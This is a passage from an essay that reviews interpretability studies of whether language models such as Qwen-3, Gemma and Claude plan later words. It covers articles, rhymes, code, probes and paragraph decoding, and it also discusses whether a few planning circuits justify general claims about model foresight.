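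The results were similar for sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". The two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were perfect. The small models could do the subtraction, since they wrote things like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. So a model can work out the later word and still not use it to choose the earlier one.

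Changing the features for the planned noun affected almost only the "an" cases, presumably because "a" is the default. The circuits fit this explanation. When a model correctly chose "an", more of the influence on its choice passed through the planning features than when it failed to. For "a", less of the influence passed through them when the model was correct, though the difference was smaller. The verbs showed the same asymmetry, with "are" as the default. So a model that gets all 458 articles right may be relying on a plan for fewer than a quarter of them.

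A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve planning, is that the internal vector for "accountant" might resemble the one for "an", so that activating the noun's features automatically makes the article likelier. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the noun's features while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. This effect was much weaker than the original one. Most of the original effect seems to pass through a second group of features that promote "an", which suggests that the model has learned a specific step from the noun to its article. The model might also have learned "an accountant" as one long word, but this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the models behaved the same way.

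When the middle-sized models (4B and 8B) wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an". Boosting the active features fixed many of these errors, so these models apparently can use a plan but often don't form a strong enough one.

The results were weaker in Spanish. The models had to choose between "el" and "la" before 411 nouns, and none of them got more than 60% of the "la" cases right. Few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. Some of the features stood for the English word, which has no gender and so can't determine the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very good at languages other than English and Chinese.

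In Chinese, a number needs a measure word before the noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the choice depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences with different measure words, then replaced the features for one sentence's noun with those for another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and generally more often in larger models. The test was small, and the researchers had picked sentences that the larger models completed as expected, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to English.

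A model's training also affects which of these tasks it can do. Hanna and Ameisen compared the Qwen-3 models, which have had extra training to follow instructions, with their base versions. The base versions were slightly better at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is". If planning were a single skill, we would expect one version to be better at both. The researchers think the difference comes from the training data, since the verb task involves arithmetic and instruction training heavily emphasizes mathematics.

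### Question answering

Maar and colleagues tested their 23 models on questions with a one-noun answer. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and computed steering vectors from 13 questions about each noun. Then they steered the models at the end of other questions. For example, when they steered a question about elephants towards "whale", models answered "whale" more often, and also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

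Steering at the end of a question, like steering at a rhyme word, may change the cue rather than a plan. But here the model chooses the article before it writes the noun, so if the article changes, the steering had an effect before the noun appeared.

It is less clear what the intervention affected. A vector that separates questions about elephants from questions about whales also separates answers that begin with "an" from answers that begin with "a", so adding it could promote the article directly, without the model using a representation of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen addressed this problem by freezing the other features, but Maar and colleagues didn't run a comparable test for articles.

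Their questions were also easy. They started with 100 nouns and 30 questions about each, kept only the questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly, and used only nouns with at least 18 such questions. Even so, steering produced the new noun much less often than an ordinary question about that noun would. The researchers suggest that the plan for an answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one of them isn't enough.

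They tried a harder version on Gemma-3-27B, their strongest model, with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The model had to continue from "Now there", and the answer was always 1 or 3. On questions whose answer was 1, steering the model towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3. Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb and the number in about 9% of cases each.

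The result for the keys question was much stronger. Steering made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have changed the number in some way other than by changing the verb. This is fairly good evidence that the model planned its answer to this question. But with only ten test questions of each kind, this one would account for nearly all of the 9% average for the verb.

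### Computer code

Programmers often have to write code that only makes sense because of what comes later. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B short Python exercises from a public collection, took the first 60 that it solved, and applied the criteria they had used on the carrot couplet. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They withheld a label when, for example, the supposedly planned token already appeared in the prompt or suppressing the features made the model write nonsense.

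In one exercise, the model had to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. Its code contained an instruction ending in `x[1]`, where the "1" selects the second item in each pair. Eight tokens before the "1", the model wrote a comma, which allowed it to add this instruction. When the researchers suppressed features that promote "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

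This looks like backward planning over a longer distance than in the grammar tasks, but suppressing the features could instead have made the model lose track of the task. The exercise asked for sorting by the "second value", which is written as "1" in Python because Python counts from zero. The features may have represented this requirement rather than a token that the model planned to write.

Another case is harder to accept as planning. The model computed a "tetrahedral number" with the formula `n*(n+1)*(n+2)//6`, and suppressing features for the "2" made it switch to an incorrect method. The researchers traced these features back to the word "find" in the instructions. A language model reads from left to right, so at "find" it has not yet read what it has to find. Its activity there can't represent a decision about which formula to use, even if changing that activity affects the formula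 later. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that some features meet their criteria even though most of the words those features promote are unrelated to the exercise.

They also tested the base version of the model, which hasn't had instruction training. It solved all 11 exercises labelled improvisation but only 7 of the 13 labelled planning. On the tetrahedral exercise, its features promoted both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features made the model write the correct formula. If these features do represent plans, a model can plan towards a wrong answer, so errors alone are not evidence that it failed to plan.

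The researchers found no clear rule for when the model plans and when it improvises. The model did both on similar exercises and even on successive tokens of the same program.

### One mechanism or several?

These experiments allow comparisons within three models.

| Model | Task | Evidence of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | "a" or "an", "is" or "are" | Good, but mostly when the less common word is right |
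| | Spanish "el" or "la" | Little |
| | Chinese measure words | Some, from ten sentences |
| | Couplets | The rhyme depends on features at the end of the first line, but the words before it don't clearly prepare for it |
| Gemma-2-2B | Python exercises | 13 of 60, by the researchers' criteria |
| | The carrot couplet | None, by the same criteria |
| Gemma-3-27B | Couplets | Good, including a planning site at the line break |
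| | Articles in answers | The article shifts under steering, perhaps directly |
| | Verbs in answers | Strong on one question, weak on average |

Qwen-3 14B plans for articles but not clearly for rhymes, so a model that plans in one task doesn't necessarily plan in another. Results from Gemma-2-2B suggest the same, but that comparison uses only one couplet and some doubtful cases in code.

A model could also plan in two tasks but use different components for each. In Gemma-2-9B, the two attention heads that bring rhyme information into a couplet's second line contributed little when the model answered questions. A different head, eight layers after the later of the two, seemed important instead. Maar and colleagues conclude that the two tasks use distinct circuits.

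Hanna and Ameisen reach a similar conclusion about Qwen-3. They describe its planning abilities as "piecemeal" and think it learns them separately for each task. Maar and colleagues, however, call implicit planning "a general mechanism" because they found it in both rhyming and question answering.

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because "general mechanism" can mean different things. It could mean that the same components do the planning in every task. Maar and colleagues' own results count against this. It could also mean that different circuits have a similar layout, in which some components represent a later word and others use that representation to choose the words before it. Maar and colleagues describe circuits "of a similar shape, but different in details", and Hanna and Ameisen also write that successful planning circuits often follow a common pattern. The two teams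 therefore largely agree about the circuits. They disagree more about how much planning there is, mainly because they use different tests.

The parts that circuits share across tasks may be the least specific to planning. The features for "accountant" seem to be the ordinary ones for that word, active whenever accountants come up, so a model could use them in other tasks too. To plan, it also needs a connection from the planned word to whatever has to come first, and this connection differs between tasks. For "accountant" it leads to the article, for "1" to the verb, and for a rhyme it could lead to a whole phrase.

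Hanna and Ameisen ran two experiments on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, to test how far these parts carry over to new text. In one, they took the features that represent a planned noun in the article task and boosted them while the model continued a story. The model often wrote the noun but much less often put "a" or "an" before it. This suggests that the features' effect on the noun carries over more easily than their effect on the article before it, but the test isn't conclusive, because a noun in a story can just as well follow "the" or "her".

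The other experiment used the few couplet features that had promoted a specific rhyming word, such as "night", slightly before the model wrote it. The researchers boosted these features on 100 story fragments and checked whether the model wrote the word, whether the text made sense up to that point, and whether the preceding words prepared for the word. One continuation changed from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". With a "dream" feature, models often wrote "recurring dream".

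Larger models adapted the text more often, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases. Those cases show that a feature found in verse can also shape a phrase in prose. The researchers imposed the word, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model plans when it writes a story on its own. They suspect the feature simply makes familiar phrases ending in that word more likely, and they say their uncertainty is "rather high".

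### Predicting exact words in ordinary text

In all the tasks so far, a later word constrains an earlier one in a way researchers could specify in advance. Most writing has no such constraint, so it's harder to know what plan to look for.

In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine found little pre-caching in small models trained on ordinary English. More recently, Ma and Rui tested whether the activity of larger models contains information about specific later words. They had the models continue 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and trained probes to predict the token a model would write a given number of steps later. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five.

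The probes became less accurate as they predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, at any layer in any of the three models. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes there predicted it much more accurately. Ma and Rui conclude that models don't carry this kind of information in text generally but build it up when a task requires it.

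This is good evidence that models don't routinely plan in ordinary text the way they do for rhymes. But in a couplet, the probe has to predict the last word of the line, however far away it is, while in ordinary text it has to predict the token exactly eight positions ahead, which will often be a word like "of". A model that already represented the next important noun, but not its exact position, would do badly on the second test.

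The result is also an average over about 21,000 positions, so it could miss occasional planning. If the model planned at 1% of positions, and the probe were 40 percentage points more accurate there than elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.4 points, less than the margin of error of about half a point.

The test also doesn't cover plans less specific than a word. For example, a writer can know that the next paragraph will be about the cost of a bridge without having chosen any of its words. Ma and Rui ran this experiment only as a comparison for their couplets, and they write that prose and code still need testing.

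### Predicting topics and other properties

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for these less specific plans in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They used probes to predict properties of a whole response from a model's activity on the prompt. They could predict the response's length, its number of reasoning steps, which character would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose at the end of a multiple-choice answer. They conclude that language models "plan ahead".

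As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model has a plan. The probe could predict the length of a response just by detecting whether the request is for a haiku or an essay.

Hanna and Ameisen tried a causal test on one of these properties, the choice of character. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 (1 is perfect) at almost every layer.

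They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal were stored there, the new animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The words before the animal didn't seem to be chosen to fit it either. One model wrote "a small, curious fox", but many other animals can be small and curious.

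This shows that these models don't fix their choice of animal at the last token. It doesn't rule out a plan, because the models could still read the first sentence of the story. The plan could be stored at an earlier position, or the models could work out a suitable animal again when they need one. Gemma-3-27B had a similar fallback in couplets, where it could use either the rhyme word or the line break. The experiment also tested only one of the properties that Dong and colleagues list.

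Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph before the model had written it. They say a model is planning if it contains information about later content that someone can decode in advance, so a successful decoder is enough to show planning. They acknowledge that a powerful decoder might infer a plan the model doesn't have, and that a decoder might fail even when there is a plan.

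The experiments mainly used Llama-3.2-3B and recorded its activity at the break between paragraphs. One method copies this activity into an otherwise empty prompt and lets the same model continue writing. The other trains a simple mapping from the activity to a vector that a separate program can turn back into text. The experiments compared the resulting text with the model's original paragraph, and with what the model wrote when given no context or only the first few tokens of that paragraph.

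| What the model or decoder received | Similarity to the real paragraph | Subject at least closely related | At least moderate match in details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.20 | 4% | not given |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | not given | 17% |
| Activity at the break, copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Activity at the break, through the trained mapping | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
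| The full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The activity at the break is therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. It often reveals the subject but rarely the details.

The comparison with an empty prompt makes this look more like planning than it may be. Neighbouring paragraphs of an article usually share a subject. If the activity at the break just records what the article has been about, a decoder will get the subject of the next paragraph roughly right, while a model given an empty prompt has no information about the subject. A better baseline would be a decoder that is given only the previous paragraph. If a decoder using the activity at the break still did better, that activity would contain information specific to the next paragraph.

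Pochinkov and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment on Gemma-2-9B, using texts that change subject between paragraphs, such as from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They copied activity from tokens around the break into an empty prompt and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Since the subject changed, the information found at the break can't just be left over from the first paragraph. But it appears only when the model is about to write on the new subject, and the researchers call the model "relatively myopic".

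They also tried to predict an outline of the whole response from the activity just after the prompt. The decoded outline matched the real outline's subject at least loosely in 61% of cases, but shared even basic details with it in only 24%. The prompts gave the document's title and a vague list of topics, so the decoder could recover the subject even if the model had planned little or nothing. Either this small model doesn't plan whole documents in any detail, or the decoder can't read such plans.

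Copying activity into an empty prompt is a stronger test than an ordinary probe, because it shows that the model itself can use the information. But an empty prompt gives the model nothing else to use, while in a real document it might rely on the preceding text and the user's instructions instead. Pochinkov and colleagues say that the causal role of this information needs more research. A more direct test would change the activity at the break in the original document and check whether the next paragraph changes subject.

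### Four measures of coverage

These results are hard to compare because "how much a model plans" can refer to at least four quantities. A study can report a high value for one of them while the others are low or unknown.

- **Share of inputs:** the proportion of sampled inputs on which an intervention confirms planning.
- **Share of influence:** on a given input, the proportion of the influence on the model's choice that passes through planning features.
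- **Distance:** the number of tokens from the first word that the plan changes to the planned word.
- **Share explained:** the proportion of the model's computation on an input that the researchers' tool can account for.

For example, suppose researchers pick 200 random points in a model's ordinary writing and test each one for planning. They confirm it at 30 points, so the share of inputs is 15%. At 24 of these points the planned word comes immediately after the first word that the plan changes, and at the other six it comes eight tokens later. The average distance is

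$$\frac{24 \times 1 + 6 \times 8}{30} = 2.4 \text{ tokens}$$

The model plans up to eight tokens ahead, but only at 3% of the points tested.

Now suppose that the tool accounts for 60% of the computation at each of the 30 points, and that 20% of the influence it can trace passes through planning features. If we can divide influence up this way, the confirmed share is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, or 12% of the total. The remaining 40% of the computation is unexplained and might involve planning or not. With $e$ for the share explained and $r$ for the share of traced influence, the true share of influence $R$ lies in the range

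$$er \le R \le er + (1 - e)$$

Here that means between 12% and 52%. The tool may also have missed plans at some of the other 170 points, so if it never reports a plan that isn't there, 15% is the minimum share of inputs with a plan.

A plan can matter even when its share of influence is low. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning features carried only a small part of the influence even when a model correctly chose "an". They think much of the rest came from features that detect the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. These features don't help the model choose between the two, so a small contribution from the noun can decide which one it writes.

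In the code study, Nainani and colleagues labelled 13 of 60 exercises (22%) as planning. If all 36 exercises without a label also involved planning, the figure would be 82%. Both figures assume that the 13 labels are right and apply only to exercises that the model solved. The sorting exercise had a distance of eight tokens, but the researchers don't report distances for all 13 exercises or the share of influence that passed through the planning features.

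For each token they examined, the researchers looked for a circuit that could reproduce at least 60% of the model's prediction with everything else in their feature set switched off. These circuits still had 20,000 to 30,000 parts. The 60% therefore measures how much of the output a circuit can reproduce, and the researchers could explain less than that in terms a person would understand.

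## When can one well-understood mechanism support a general claim?

Measuring how often a model plans takes a lot of sampling, but scientists don't always need a large sample to generalise. An anatomist who dissects one frog and finds a heart with three chambers can be confident that the next frog of that species has one too. If the anatomist also finds a beetle in the frog's stomach, she learns little about what the next frog has eaten. Frogs of the same species inherit the same heart structure, while a frog's last meal depends on what happened to pass by.

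The best argument for generalising from a few planning circuits works like the inference about the heart. If we know how a model plans one line of verse, and the same mechanism works elsewhere, then the model plans there too. This needs two premises:

1. The same components operate on the new inputs, with the same effect on the words in between.
2. Nothing else in the model overrides them.

Within one model, the first premise has strong initial support because the model uses the same weights on every input. The components used to plan "rabbit" are therefore present whenever Claude writes. But on another input, they can be inactive or have a different effect. Two models trained separately don't share components, so any similarity between them has to come from similar data, design and training.

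### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over to a new case unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this policy makes it easiest to generalise when we know least, because we then know of no differences between the cases.

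A better policy is to check that the mechanism is the same in the new case. But if researchers have to study the mechanism there anyway, they no longer need the original case. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. His solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only the stages where an important difference is likely.

His main example is aflatoxins, toxins that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Nobody could ethically test them on people, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxified aflatoxins very effectively, while rats and humans did not. This made the rat the better model, and the researchers didn't have to follow the whole process in a living person.

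To judge whether a planning circuit generalizes, researchers should compare how the planned word connects to the words before it in different kinds of text. The features for the planned word are a poor test because the model also uses them when it isn't planning. The separate circuits for rhymes and questions in Gemma-2-9B suggest that the connection is more likely to differ. When researchers find a feature for a later word in a new kind of text, they should suppress it and check whether the words in between change.

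The circle is less of a problem for open models than for toxicology, since anyone can run an open model on a new input and intervene. Researchers need to extrapolate about open models only because they can't test every input. For Claude, outsiders can't make even a partial comparison.

A finding can sometimes be extrapolated from one case to another even when the two differ. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, says that any account of extrapolation must explain how it can be justified despite causally relevant differences. For instance, suppose a model prepared for a word six words ahead in verse but only one word ahead in prose. Someone extrapolating from the finding about verse would correctly predict that the model plans in prose, but not how far ahead.

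### The dilemma of case studies

Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, is more pessimistic. He discusses philosophers who support their theories with episodes from the history of science. If they choose an episode because it fits their theory, they may have shaped the evidence to fit. If they start from the episode instead, they can't justify a general claim, because it is "unreasonable to generalize from one case or even two or three". He adds that there are no agreed criteria for what counts as a case.

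The same dilemma arises for planning. Planning is especially useful for writing couplets, so couplets are poor evidence about other text, even though the Claude team had expected to find improvisation. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rabbit couplet is a case of rhyming verse, of any text whose ending has to meet a condition, or of writing in general.

Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz, in *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, restate the first half of Pitt's dilemma as a worry about selection bias. Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, replies that case studies can show how scientists reach the same object by several independent routes, which helps correct each route's biases. Similarly, steering and patching, which are independent methods, both indicate that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break. Their agreement makes the finding about couplets more secure but does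 not extend it to anything else.

Pitt's second point is too strong as a general rule, since one frog's heart is good evidence about frog hearts in general. It holds when nothing connects the cases, which may well be true of episodes in the history of science. Whether it holds for neural networks depends on how much they reuse the same mechanisms.

### Do networks reuse mechanisms?

The field has no established theory of when a finding about one model should hold for another, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues. The best available evidence comes from studies of mechanisms other than planning.

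Early studies trained small networks on a single mathematical task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group composition, which means combining two operations, such as two rotations, into one. The networks consistently learned the same general algorithm, and the researchers could describe the whole family of circuits that might implement it. But which of those circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

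*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found a larger difference. Earlier work had shown that networks could add numbers on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, by treating the numbers as angles and adding them. Networks with a similar structure often used a different method, which finds the midpoint between the two positions on the circle and works out the answer from that. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. So two similar networks can give the same answers by different methods, even on a simple task.

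Studies of language models have found more consistency. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits through training and across models of different sizes, including one that completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. The overall algorithm often stayed the same even when individual components changed, which they sometimes did substantially late in training. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the circuits Gemma-2-2B uses to combine two facts look similar to Claude's, although Claude is much more capable.

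This depends on being able to tell when two circuits are really different, which is hard. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using a copying task. A model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They made versions of the task with rarer and more common words and searched for the circuit in each. With five models, five conditions and three searches per condition, they found 75 circuits.

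The circuits looked different, and those for rarer words were larger in most of the models. But even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different results. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches. Even so, the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data.

To find out whether the differences mattered, the team took the connections common to all five conditions and added those unique to one condition. If the unique connections did something special for words of that frequency, they should have helped mainly with those words. The researchers measured this as

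$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on its own condition}}$$

In the largest model, the connections unique to a condition raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much.

A test that always found the same mechanism would be useless, so the researchers also trained small networks on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a table it had memorised. In six networks, they confirmed separately that the two rules relied on different components.

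| Measure | Same rule, rarer or more common words | Two different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits from the same condition | 0.385–0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between circuits from different conditions | 0.366–0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81–0.97 | −0.06 |

Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The test showed a clear difference between the two rules but not between rare and common words. A likely reason is that a network has several routes that do the same job. The search removes connections one at a time, and tiny differences in the data can decide which route survives.

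Finding different components in two tasks isn't enough to show that a model plans by different mechanisms in each. The evidence for separate circuits in Gemma-2-9B is stronger because the heads that mattered for rhymes contributed little when the model answered questions. It would be stronger still if researchers had tested whether each circuit could perform the other's task.

The opposite mistake is to infer a shared mechanism from shared components, because two tasks can use the same attention heads differently. Makou and colleagues warn against comparing whole components, citing a study in which circuits for two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads. In their own experiments, the connections common to all five conditions scored between 0.12 and 0.62 by themselves. The scores rose to between 0.51 and 0.99 when the researchers also kept every other connection leading out of the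 same components.

Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words and used small models. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, complexity or subject of a task, and found that circuits sometimes carried over in both directions, sometimes in only one and sometimes in neither. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for arithmetic with three numbers also worked with two, but a circuit for two numbers didn't work with three. Rai and colleagues also cite work showing that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single method. The two teams used different models and criteria, but together their results suggest that a mechanism is more likely to keep working after a change of vocabulary than after a change in the form of the task. That is encouraging for generalising from one couplet to others. Going from couplets to letters or computer code is a much bigger change,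 and the first premise needs separate evidence there.

### When something else wins

The second premise can fail even when the first holds, as it did when Leela looked ahead to a winning sacrifice and then played a safe move. The Claude study contains similar conflicts, though not about planning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Claude didn't recognise the name. Some features pushed it to name a sport, but features that signal it can't answer outweighed them, and Claude apologised. When the researchers activated features that normally signal a familiar name, Claude named a seemingly random sport. The mechanism for naming a sport had therefore been working the first time, even though it didn't determine the output.

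A model can plan a word and then end the line with a different one. In the carrot couplet, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, but only one of these words could end the line. If a planning mechanism operated on 80% of new inputs and determined the output on 70% of those, it would determine the output on only 56% of all new inputs. So researchers who find the mechanism in new text also have to check what the model then writes.

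### How the Claude study tested breadth

Lindsey and colleagues did more to test how widely some other mechanisms apply. While studying how Claude computes 36 + 59, they found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They then looked at other texts in which this feature was active, including a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement period in the table began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45.

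Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, Claude apparently added the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, which gives 1995. The researchers replaced the feature it used for this sum with one for adding two numbers that end in 9. The prediction changed to 1998, as they expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that Claude uses the same component for plain sums and for citations.

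But the researchers found these texts by looking for places where the feature was active. This method can show that Claude uses the feature in surprising contexts, but not how often Claude uses it when a text requires addition. The researchers also don't know how Claude detects that a citation requires addition.

Researchers first asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three graphs. The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language, but the researchers had to make the new features six times as active as normal.

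They also ran a broader test on paragraphs about many subjects, each with a French and a Chinese translation. For each pair of languages, they counted the features active in both versions of a paragraph and divided by the number active in either. As a baseline, they did the same with unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. This test covers much more text than the three prompts, but it measures only which features are active, and the drop from 20 features to 10 in the first experiment shows that active features don't always have much influence.

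To study how Claude refuses harmful requests, researchers made graphs for 200 varied requests and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential. The same could be done with 200 poems to find which features regularly take part in planning a rhyme.

### A comparable test for planning

Searching for texts that activate the "rabbit" feature would mostly turn up texts about rabbits. A breadth test for planning has to look for the feature in a particular role, active before the word appears and affecting what comes in between. Researchers could do this in four steps:

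1. Have the model write many kinds of text, and find places where a feature for a word is active several tokens before the model writes the word. Leave out texts that have already mentioned the word or its subject.
2. Measure how often the same feature is active in similar texts where the word never appears. This is the equivalent of comparing unrelated paragraphs.
3. Replace the feature with one for a different word and let the model continue. If the model was planning, the new word should appear and the words before it should change to suit it, much as 1995 changed to 1998.
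4. Disable the components that connect the planned word to its lead-up in couplets, and check whether this also disrupts the preparation in other text.

If the model passed the first three steps on letters, stories and code, it would be planning in all of them. Passing the fourth as well would show that a single mechanism was responsible, and only then would the circuit from the couplet be a good guide to the rest. If the model failed the fourth, it would still be planning in all of them, but by several mechanisms that researchers would have to study separately.

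Two results come close to the third step. Lindsey and colleagues injected a "green" feature from a different poem into the carrot couplet, so a planned-word feature can at least transfer between poems. Hanna and Ameisen moved couplet features into simple stories, where the features sometimes shaped a phrase too. But in both experiments the researchers supplied the planned word, so a model that passed the third step would still need to pass the first two.

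### Should training produce general planning?

Another argument for a general claim is based on how models learn. People plan what they write, whether letters, code or verse, so a model trained to predict human text would often do better if it could tell where the text was heading. Training should therefore favour planning in all kinds of text, and a circuit found in couplets would be one visible part of a general ability.

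Next-token training rewards planning less than one might think. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct previous tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself, a method called teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan. In their task, several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the only one that reaches the goal.

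Only the first step is hard, because choosing the right path requires looking ahead to the goal. During training, however, the model is given the correct first step before it predicts the second, and from there it can follow the path. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains how this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "Clever Hans cheat", leaves too little training signal for learning the first step. When the model later has to write the path by itself, it guesses the first step, so with five paths it would be right about one time in five.

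Bachmann and Nagarajan found that both types of network they tried failed in this way, although the task is easy to learn in principle. They also report preliminary evidence that training a model to predict several tokens at once solves the problem. The result shows that a model can be trained on a task that requires planning without learning to plan. It doesn't show that next-token training can never produce planning, and the accountant circuit is a counterexample to that claim.

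Hanna and Ameisen apply the same idea to articles. If a model fails to predict "an", training penalises it for that token but then supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. They also suggest that planning is hard to learn, because a model needs a different way of preparing for the planned word in each kind of context. It may therefore learn to plan only after it has used up simpler ways of improving its predictions.

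A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token. If planning helps at a fraction $f$ of all tokens, the average penalty falls by

$$f \, (\log p_{\text{with planning}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose planning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.9, but only at one token in a thousand. The average penalty falls by about 0.0015. If learning common phrases a little better raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 at every token, the average penalty would fall by about 0.02, or 13 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a large benefit at a few tokens can reduce the average penalty less than a tiny benefit at every token.

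If this is right, models should learn to plan first where it is common and easy, and only later elsewhere. That fits the findings that Qwen-3 14B plans for articles but not clearly for rhymes, and that larger models plan more. Another possible explanation is that small models lack the capacity. Hanna and Ameisen offer their explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it. Researchers could test it by examining copies of a model saved during training, as Tigges and colleagues did for other circuits, to see whether planning appears only after simpler improvements have slowed down.

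The argument from training is stronger for models that also learn from their own output. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a model writes a whole answer before training rewards or penalises it. A bad early choice can spoil the rest of the answer, because no correct token is supplied to replace it. Hanna and Ameisen think such models may face more pressure to plan. Their comparison of Qwen-3 with its base versions doesn't settle this, because the results were mixed and the comparison wasn't designed to isolate the effect of this kind of training.

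## How broad must planning be before it counts as foresight?

Whether a model has foresight depends partly on how much planning the word implies, so an exact count of when it plans wouldn't settle the question. Someone who has seen it plan one couplet and someone who expects it to plan everywhere can both say that "the model plans ahead".

### How a general sentence can be true of few cases

"The model plans ahead" is a generic, a sentence that generalises without a word such as "all", "most" or "usually". Most familiar generics are about kinds, as in "tigers are striped", but Cohen, in *Genericity*, also counts sentences that generalise about one individual. A sentence about one model generalises over the occasions when the model writes.

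Whether a generic statement is true depends only loosely on how many members of the group fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example "ticks carry Lyme disease", which people accept although only about 1% of ticks carry it. They reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. "Books are paperbacks" is false, but it becomes true if we add "usually".

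One explanation for the ticks is that people accept a generic more readily when the property matters to them, especially if it is harmful. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* summarises this idea, known as the striking property hypothesis. In an experiment described in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, adults accepted 77% of sentences like "sharks attack people", compared with 96% of sentences like "tigers have stripes". Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed that danger has an effect but think earlier work may have overestimated it. Planning by a machine is surprising and, to some people, worrying, so people may accept "the model plans ahead" on the basis of a few cases. This is only a conjecture, since these studies weren't about machines.

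Generics can also be ambiguous. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can mean that typhoons in general come from there, or that the area regularly produces some. Similarly, "Claude plans ahead" can mean that Claude generally plans when it writes, or only that planning sometimes happens in Claude. The rabbit couplet supports something close to the second, weaker reading.

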